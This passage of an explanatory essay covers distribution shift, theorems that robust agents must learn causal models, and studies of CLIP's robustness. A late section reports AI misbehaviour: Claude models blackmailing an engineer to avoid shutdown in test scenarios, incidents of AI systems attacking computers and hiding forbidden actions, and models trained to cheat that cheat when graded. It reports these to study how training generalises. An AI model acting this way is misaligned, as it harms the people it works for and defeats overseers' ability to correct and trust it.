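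An average can also hide such a failure. Suppose 85% of the test patients come from hospitals where the mark is right in 90% of cases, and the other 15% come from a hospital where it is right in 10%. The model that follows the mark is then 78% accurate overall, compared with 75% for the model that follows the sign, but it misdiagnoses 90% of the patients at the last hospital.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for hidden groups of this kind in widely used benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, searches the test data for subsets on which models that do better in the training environments do worse. Some of the subsets it found contained more than half of the standard test set. Such a search is likely to find a few subsets by chance, so their size and the recognisable similarities among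 their examples are better evidence than their existence. These results suggest that unstable features do more harm on real data than average scores indicate.

This does not show that the causal methods tested so far are useful in practice. A benchmark without harmful shifts in unstable features is a poor test of those methods, but it may still be a fair sample of the shifts that most developers face. To justify using a causal method, someone has to show both that harmful shifts in unstable features occur in practice and that the method handles them better than ordinary training does.

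### What a fair test would need

The shift should occur naturally rather than be created by the researchers, and it should make some unstable feature less useful than the stable alternative. The training environments must also differ enough to expose the unstable feature without making it obvious which feature to rely on. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) illustrates this with the coloured digits. Adding a second training environment with reversed colours brought the standard methods' worst accuracy much closer to their typical accuracy, but the gap stayed large when the added environment had colours in the usual direction.

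For a fair comparison, every method should use the same network, data augmentation and number of tuning attempts, and nobody should use the new environment to choose settings. The results should include performance in the worst environment as well as the average. Methods that adapt see data from the new environment, so they should also be compared with an ordinarily trained model that receives the same data.

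Few published tests on real data meet all these conditions. Nastl and Hardt name two medical problems where causal methods look promising. The first is using hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia among people outside hospital. If doctors give intensive care to pneumonia patients who have asthma, asthma could appear to protect patients in the records, and relying on this pattern would be dangerous for people at home. The second is predicting deaths in hospital after a change of record-keeping software, which alters how staff record an illness but not the illness itself.

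They also mention promising results for a newer causal method on photographs of wild animals. On Terra Incognita, a collection of such photographs in DomainBed, IRM scored 47.9% and ordinary training 47.2%, a difference within the margin of error. When the researchers chose settings using the hidden environment, ordinary training scored higher, at 52.7% to IRM's 50.9%.

The case for adaptation is somewhat stronger. In the handwriting test by Zhang and colleagues, each new writer was a real environment. A network trained to adapt, which needed no causal graph, beat an ordinarily trained one by more than four points, even when both used the new writer's unlabelled characters.

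## Must a robust learner have a causal model?

On most real benchmarks, methods designed to find causal structure have done no better than ordinary training. It could still be true that any learner that copes well with shifts has learned causal structure, however it was trained. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

The umbrella example shows why it is plausible that a robust learner must have a causal model. Suppose two learners fit the dry-season data perfectly, but one correctly models rain as the cause of umbrella-carrying, while the other models umbrella-carrying as the cause of rain. Someone then makes the neighbour carry an umbrella every day, and both learners are given this information. The first still assigns rain a probability of 20% each day, so it predicts dry weather and is right 80% of the time. The second assigns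 rain a probability of 69%, so it predicts rain and is right 20% of the time.

Richens and Everitt point out that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 shows only that some optimal controller chooses its actions deterministically from the system's state. A controller that always did the same thing would meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't prove the claim people have often cited it for, that any good controller must have a model of the system it controls.

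### The three theorems

In Richens and Everitt's setup, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible in the same environment. Low regret is a stricter standard than good worst-case performance. In the scanner example, the predictor that uses only the medical sign has the best worst-case accuracy, but it gets 75% at hospitals where another predictor would get 90%, so its regret there is 0.15.

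The shifts are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Examples include setting the value to a constant, adding 2 to it, and swapping yes and no. A mixture of local interventions applies each one with a certain probability. Describing these shifts doesn't require knowing the causal graph, so the theorems don't assume that the agent already knows it.

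Richens and Everitt prove three things:

1. If an agent's policies are optimal under all mixtures of local interventions, they determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly.
2. If the agent's regret is never more than δ, its policies determine an approximate model. The error in each conditional probability is at most γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly while δ is small. The recovered graph contains no false arrows but may omit weak ones.
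3. Conversely, a correct causal model is enough to work out an optimal policy after any soft intervention. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most a small amount ε, the regret grows linearly with ε.

The first two results require that some shift changes the best decision, since otherwise the agent could ignore its environment. They also allow for exceptions, such as environments where a variable's effects on the expected utility cancel exactly, but an environment with randomly chosen probabilities and utilities has probability zero of being an exception.

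### How behaviour reveals the model

Suppose Y is 1 with probability 0.8, and an agent earns a point for guessing Y correctly. It guesses 1. An experimenter now sets Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, and the agent knows q. The probability that Y is 1 becomes

0.8 × (1 − q)

The agent should switch its guess to 0 when this falls below one half, which happens once q exceeds 0.375. An observer who doesn't know the original probability can vary q, see where the guess changes, and calculate the probability as 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

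An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, the switch may come anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, and the observer's estimate will be between 0.73 and 0.89. Halving the regret roughly halves the error.

The same method can reveal an arrow in the causal graph. Suppose the agent guesses whether the neighbour has an umbrella without seeing the weather. The experimenter can control the weather and also force the less likely umbrella outcome with probability q.

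| Weather | Agent's guess at q = 0 | Guess changes at | Inferred chance of an umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | no umbrella | q = 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Always rain | umbrella | q = 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Always dry | no umbrella | q = 0.44 | 0.10 |

Forcing the weather changes the chance of an umbrella, so rain must affect umbrellas. The observer can also work out r, the normal probability of rain, by solving 0.26 = 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r), which gives r = 0.2. Both results come from the agent's guesses about umbrellas, though it never made a guess about rain. The general proof works back in the same way from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, then to the causes of those.

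Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and an arrow between them. They simulated agents that chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret limit. Even when the limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the procedure found the arrow's direction in about 90% of environments, against 50% for guessing. The researchers calculated the agents' decisions from the true model, so the experiment tested the observer's procedure and not learning. The observer also knew the utility function and which variables existed.

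### How demanding are the conditions?

The set of shifts is extremely large because mixtures of interventions that fix every variable can produce any distribution over the variables, including ones in which every mechanism has changed. The theorems therefore require an agent to cope with much more than localised changes.

An agent that faces fewer shifts may need to know less. If q never exceeded 0.3 in the example with Y, an agent that always guessed 1 would be optimal throughout. The observer could conclude only that the original probability was at least 0.71. Richens and Everitt expect that agents which cope with a smaller set of shifts have learned some but not all causal relations.

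The agent also knows which shift has occurred, as a doctor might when moving to a ward where all the patients have received a certain drug. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a forum post about the paper, objects that real agents have to detect changes through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the theorem still applies, because coping with an unknown shift is strictly harder. An agent that can cope without being told the shift could also cope when told, by ignoring the information.

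The reply is logically correct, but there may be no such agents. If the agent guessing Y had no information about q, it would have to guess the same way for every q, so it couldn't do well both at q = 0, where Y is usually 1, and at q = 1, where Y is always 0. For shifts that don't affect what the agent observes, the theorem is true, but no agent could satisfy its assumptions.

A further condition is that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. A weather forecaster meets this condition because its forecasts do not change the weather, but a robot that moves objects violates it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They prove that agents that adapt to shifts must have learned the causal model even when their actions change the environment, and give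 an algorithm for extracting it.

The theorems also imply that no method trained only on data from a single environment can guarantee low regret under all these shifts without a further assumption, because such data usually leave some causal directions undetermined. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden within the problem of transfer to new environments. A learner can in principle solve it using unlabelled data from shifted environments.

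### Does the agent represent the model it reveals?

Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, because anyone who has the policy can work out the model. The forum post argues that the term "world model" is misleading here, because it suggests that the agent consults a part of its own mind. It compares the result to a well-known theorem that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising a utility function, though they may not have such a function in mind. The observer also chooses the variables of the recovered model, whereas a model inside the agent would have its own.

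The objection is right about what the theorems prove. The agent guessing Y could follow a single rule, "guess 1 if q is below 0.375", and behave perfectly without storing 0.8 or calculating any probabilities.

However, such rules soon become impractical. If an experimenter can leave each of ten yes-or-no variables alone, fix it at yes, fix it at no or reverse it, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations before any mixing. Ten mechanisms are usually far easier to store than a million separate policies, so an agent with limited memory would likely represent something like the causal model. This argument depends on efficiency and is not part of the proof.

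Showing that a network uses a model requires looking inside it. Richens and Everitt cite work on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is stronger evidence that the network uses a model than its behaviour alone could give, but it comes from one small, fully known world.

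### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that face new goals in an environment that stays the same. The environment has a finite number of states. A world model here is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. Goals can have up to n steps, and the agent achieves each one with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The researchers prove that its policy determines every such P to within

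√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.8 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one that succeeds half as often. An agent that can manage long tasks must therefore have accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails.

The proof again uses the point where the agent's choice changes. Suppose a robot's push opens a door with probability 0.8. The robot must push ten times and commit in advance to one of two outcomes, "the door opens at most k times" or "it opens more than k times". A good agent chooses "more than k" up to k = 7 and "at most k" from k = 8, which shows that the probability is about 0.8.

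This result requires an agent that plans ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the recovered model's average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

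The result covers any agent that performs well enough, but it implies less causal knowledge than the 2024 theorems do. An agent that can predict tomorrow's combination of rain and umbrellas after each of its actions can plan for any goal without knowing which of the two causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. They also state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. An agent that plans badly may also know more than its behaviour reveals.

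Their proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals. For agents that act at random, the new proof requires δ to be below one half. Some limit is unavoidable, because an agent that chooses between two alternatives by tossing a coin has at least half the best possible chance of success, whatever the probabilities are.

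### How much does one goal reveal?

An agent with a single goal needs to know much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who starts with no idea how an environment with n states and m actions works. The observer then learns which policy is optimal for one reward function. They prove that this provides exactly

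n log₂ m

bits of information about the environment. There are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state, and each is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore rules out all but one part in mⁿ.

With 20 states and 5 actions, as in Richens and colleagues' experiment, this comes to about 46 bits. A full model of such an environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy gives a very incomplete picture of it. The policy only lists the best action in each state, and nobody could use it to calculate what would happen after any particular action. Carrying information about the world is therefore a much weaker property than having a model that can make predictions.

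Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how the agent represents this information. Their result covers only optimal agents that see the whole state, have no memory and never act at random.

### What must an agent's memory contain?

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to a claim about what is inside the agent. It proves several *selection theorems*, which derive facts about an agent's internal structure from its performance. The theorems require the agent to do well only on average over a set of tasks, and they allow it to randomise its actions and to see only part of its environment.

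The tasks are bets on whether an event will happen after a certain sequence of actions. If the better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the agent chooses the worse one with probability w, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For an event with probability 0.8, m is 0.3, so an agent that bets wrongly 10% of the time loses 7.5%. Low regret therefore means the agent rarely bets wrongly when the odds are clear.

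Suppose a robot may be in either of two corridors that look identical. The door ahead opens 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other, and only the robot's earlier route shows which corridor it is in. If its memory is in the same state in both corridors, it will make the same bet about the door in both, and its average loss will be 37.5%. A robot that does better must have different memory states in the two corridors, but this doesn't imply that it has separate parts for separate mechanisms.

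Nayebi also proves that simple bets don't determine the probabilities, because an agent would bet the same way on an event with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance. An observer can recover the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning, much as the experimenter varied q.

Knowing exactly what each action leads to is not enough to determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a drug and a placebo each cure half of all patients. The patients the drug cured might all have recovered on the placebo, or none might have, and the cure rates fit both possibilities.

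Nayebi's theorems also apply only to distinctions that the tasks test. If the robot never had to bet on the doors, it could treat the two corridors as the same place without performing any worse. So how much of the world's structure a capable agent must learn depends on the variety of tasks and shifts it handles well.

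## Does training on very broad data remove the problem?

Most of the learners described so far trained on a handful of environments. The largest current models train on much of the public internet, which contains photographs, sketches and descriptions of almost everything. Some researchers therefore doubt that distribution shift needs special methods. They argue that if the training data are varied enough, few situations will be new, and a model that does better on ordinary tests will also do better under distribution shift.

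To see how this could work in the scanner example, suppose a developer pools equally large datasets from many hospitals. The mark agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases at some hospitals and in 10% at the rest. The medical sign is right in 75% of cases at every hospital.

| Hospitals where the mark is right 90% of the time | Mark's agreement in the pooled data | Pooled predictor follows | Accuracy where the mark is right 90% of the time | Accuracy where it is right 10% of the time |
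|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | mark | 90% | 10% |
| 90% of them | 82% | mark | 90% | 10% |
| 80% of them | 74% | sign | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 50% | sign | 75% | 75% |

With a varied enough mix of hospitals, ordinary training produces a model that ignores the mark, without any causal graph or penalty. If other details of the image reveal which kind of hospital it came from, a large network could do even better, reaching 90% everywhere. Only the mix of hospitals matters, so adding more patients in the same proportions would not help.

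### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong support for the idea that better models are better everywhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, they trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on familiar data and on shifted data. They plotted one accuracy against the other, stretching both scales so that a step from 98% to 99% is longer than one from 50% to 51%. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. In the table, an R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

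| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A new collection of the same kinds of object | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wild animals, networks pre-trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
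| Wild animals, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Models can fall on a straight line and still lose accuracy under the shift. If the shift lowers every model's score by half a unit on the stretched scale (the inverse of the normal distribution function), a model with 84% accuracy on familiar data would get 69% on the shifted data, and one with 98% would get 94%. The better model loses 4 percentage points instead of 15, so ordinary improvements in accuracy on familiar data also reduce the loss from the shift.

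In Miller and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, changing the size of the network, the length of training or the number of examples moved a model along the line but not off it. This is consistent with the view that ordinary accuracy matters most. It is also discouraging for anyone hoping to gain robustness by collecting more of the same data.

There were clear exceptions, such as detecting tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one, so ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to how a tumour detector would do there. The variation remained after averaging ten training runs of each model, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. The relation was also weak for some artificial distortions, such as random noise added to photographs.

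The straight lines look less reassuring now, because the later OODSelect study found that an average that follows the line can hide large groups of cases on which the better models do worse.

### Which part of CLIP's training made it robust?

CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, scored well above the line. It learned from 400 million images by matching each one to its caption. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. On the new collection of ImageNet-style photographs, CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy, while most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12.

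Researchers measure this advantage as *effective robustness*. They fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on shifted data from ordinary accuracy, using models trained on ImageNet, and then calculate

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(ordinary accuracy)

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so its success did not show which difference mattered. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible explanations: the number of images, the kind of images, captions in training, phrases at test time, and the loss function.

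Earlier experiments had dealt with the number of images. Training on a random subset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one network to match these pictures with their text and another to predict the usual class labels. When accuracy on shifted data was plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, both networks fell on the same line as other ImageNet models, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

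They then tried the reverse, keeping a broader set of pictures and removing most of the language. They took a network that had learned from about 15 million Flickr images without text. For the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, they trained the network to predict that class. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions. The two models had about the same effective robustness.

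Over a hundred experiments with different phrases at test time, some padded with random words, produced no real gain. Networks trained on ImageNet with loss functions similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness either.

The remaining explanation is the kind of images used, and Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's more diverse training distribution is the main cause of its robustness. They rule out the other explanations convincingly, but attributing the effect to diversity goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the Flickr collection and ImageNet differ in many respects and the experiments did not vary diversity alone. Captions still help indirectly, because they spare developers from labelling millions of pictures by hand.

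### Had CLIP already seen the test?

Another explanation is that the web data used for training already contains the test images, or very similar ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for near-copies of a standard set of sketches in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They found near-copies for 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had near-copies in the training data, but only 35% of those with no close match.

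To find out how much this similarity matters, the researchers started with a reduced collection of about 200 million images, including all of ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet image and removed every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. The remaining data were therefore no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They then retrained CLIP from scratch on these data.

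| Images removed | Number removed | Ordinary photographs | Sketches | Art and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Too similar to the test sketches | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 points. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would get only about 14% of the sketches right, so the retrained CLIP was still roughly 30 points ahead. Near-copies evidently explain a small part of CLIP's robustness.

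This does not show that CLIP could recognise sketches if it had never seen one. The procedure removed training images that closely matched a test image. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but left in sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not try to remove all sketches, because they saw no clean way to define the category, which might include a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug in a photograph.

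The amount of data mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers instead discarded the images least like six standard test sets, 100 million images were enough to roughly match the model trained on 200 million. Using less data in this way is useful for anyone who cares about those six tests, but the result doesn't show what a model needs for a shift that nobody has anticipated.

### Fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit

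Developers often fine-tune a broadly trained model, meaning they continue training it on data for one job. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. Accuracy on shifted data need not fall too. If fine-tuning adds ten points to ordinary accuracy and two to accuracy on shifted data, the model is better at both but has less effective robustness, because it has moved closer to the line.

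The damage could be worse in the scanner example. Suppose a model has learned from a balanced mix of hospitals to use only the sign. If one hospital then fine-tunes it on its own patients, for whom the mark is right 90% of the time, ordinary training will again favour the mark. With enough fine-tuning, the model's accuracy would rise from 75% to 90% at that hospital and fall to 10% at hospitals where the mark is reversed.

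Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, argue that some parameters of a broadly trained model may already suit environments the developer has never seen, and that updating every parameter could undo this. Their method updates only a small share of the parameters. It selects those with a large loss gradient in every training environment, then drops the ones whose gradients vary most between environments. In the hospital example, a parameter that increases reliance on the mark would be dropped in the second step if the fine-tuning data included a hospital with a reversed mark, but kept otherwise.

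They report better results than leading domain generalisation methods on DomainBed. Their theoretical bound on the error in a new environment supports updating few parameters, but it also includes a term for how much the new environment differs from the old ones. No change made to the parameters in advance can guarantee that this term will be small.

### Language models and alignment training

Such experiments are harder to run on language models. A researcher who trains a small network from scratch knows exactly what it has seen, but its training data lacks the breadth that might solve the problem. Frontier models are trained on much broader data, but hardly anyone can be sure that a task is new to them. AVICI's failures on unfamiliar mechanisms and Chinchilla's difficulty with a new feature when its examples lacked explanations are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

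Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, is a better test case because the developers know which situations it covered. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had learned good behaviour almost entirely from conversations. Testers then put them in fictional situations where they acted as agents with access to tools such as email, and the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the training. They think that in situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on what its original training text suggests an AI would do, and much of the text about AI is science fiction. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

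The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios. Amounts are in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
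| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising. In those conversations the user faces the dilemma, and the AI has no tools and takes no action, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test. The advice data also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour, whereas training on the similar dilemmas brought no such improvement. Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn that training on cases like the test is risky, because it removes the visible symptom and may leave the rest of the problem.

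The content of the advice conversations mattered at least as much as the choice of situations, so making training data as unlike the test as possible is not enough. Claude had rewritten each answer in these conversations to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

More varied training data also helped. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations produced a small but significant improvement in the agent scenarios, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. These experiments used Sonnet 4 and smaller models, which are now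 well behind the frontier, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

More recent experience is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post mentions real incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found training that generalised after trying many versions that generalised less well, and a method that works on blackmail scenarios can still fail in a situation nobody thought to test.

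### When does narrow training spread?

Nobody can yet predict reliably how broadly a given piece of training will generalise. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments with opposite results. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure computer code, and it became immoral in general, for example suggesting that a bored user try taking expired medicines. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks, but it was no worse than the normal model at refusing to help with a terrorist plot, unless it was told in the prompt that its answer would be graded.

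Both results cast doubt on the hope that a local change needs only local relearning. In the first experiment, changing one habit also changed many others, as if they all depended on a single hidden variable for the model's character. In the second, the model seems to have learned a rule that applies when a grader is present, much as a network might learn to trust the mark only at certain hospitals. Such a rule contains the damage only until the cue appears elsewhere.

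How a model generalises from fine-tuning also depends on what it learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different sets of values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with both sets of values, so the earlier documents determined how each model extended the examples to new cases.

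### Does broad data replace causal structure?

Broad data can supply the varied interventions from which a learner could work out causal structure. The hospitals in the first table differ because of interventions on one mechanism, P(mark | disease). Pooling their data gave ordinary training the evidence needed to ignore the mark. Invariant risk minimisation tries to achieve the same result with a penalty. Internet text also describes experiments and their results, and Lampinen and colleagues' agents could learn an experimental strategy from someone else's experiments. If Richens and Everitt's theorems are a guide, a learner that coped with every such shift would have had to learn the causal structure.

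Broad data does not help with a mechanism that never varied in the data, or varied too rarely to matter. For example, when 90% of the hospitals had a reliable mark, the pooled predictor still relied on it. Broad data also cannot give one right answer when the correct label depends on something missing from the model's input, such as which group of readers is judging a sentence.

The CLIP studies do not settle whether broadly trained networks learn separate mechanisms. CLIP may represent what an object is separately from how it is depicted, in which case a change from photograph to sketch is local. Or its training data may contain enough sketches of enough things that most new sketches are close to a training example. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point to an experiment that would help to distinguish these explanations, in which a model is trained on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs,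 then tested on whether it recognises a sketch of a dog.
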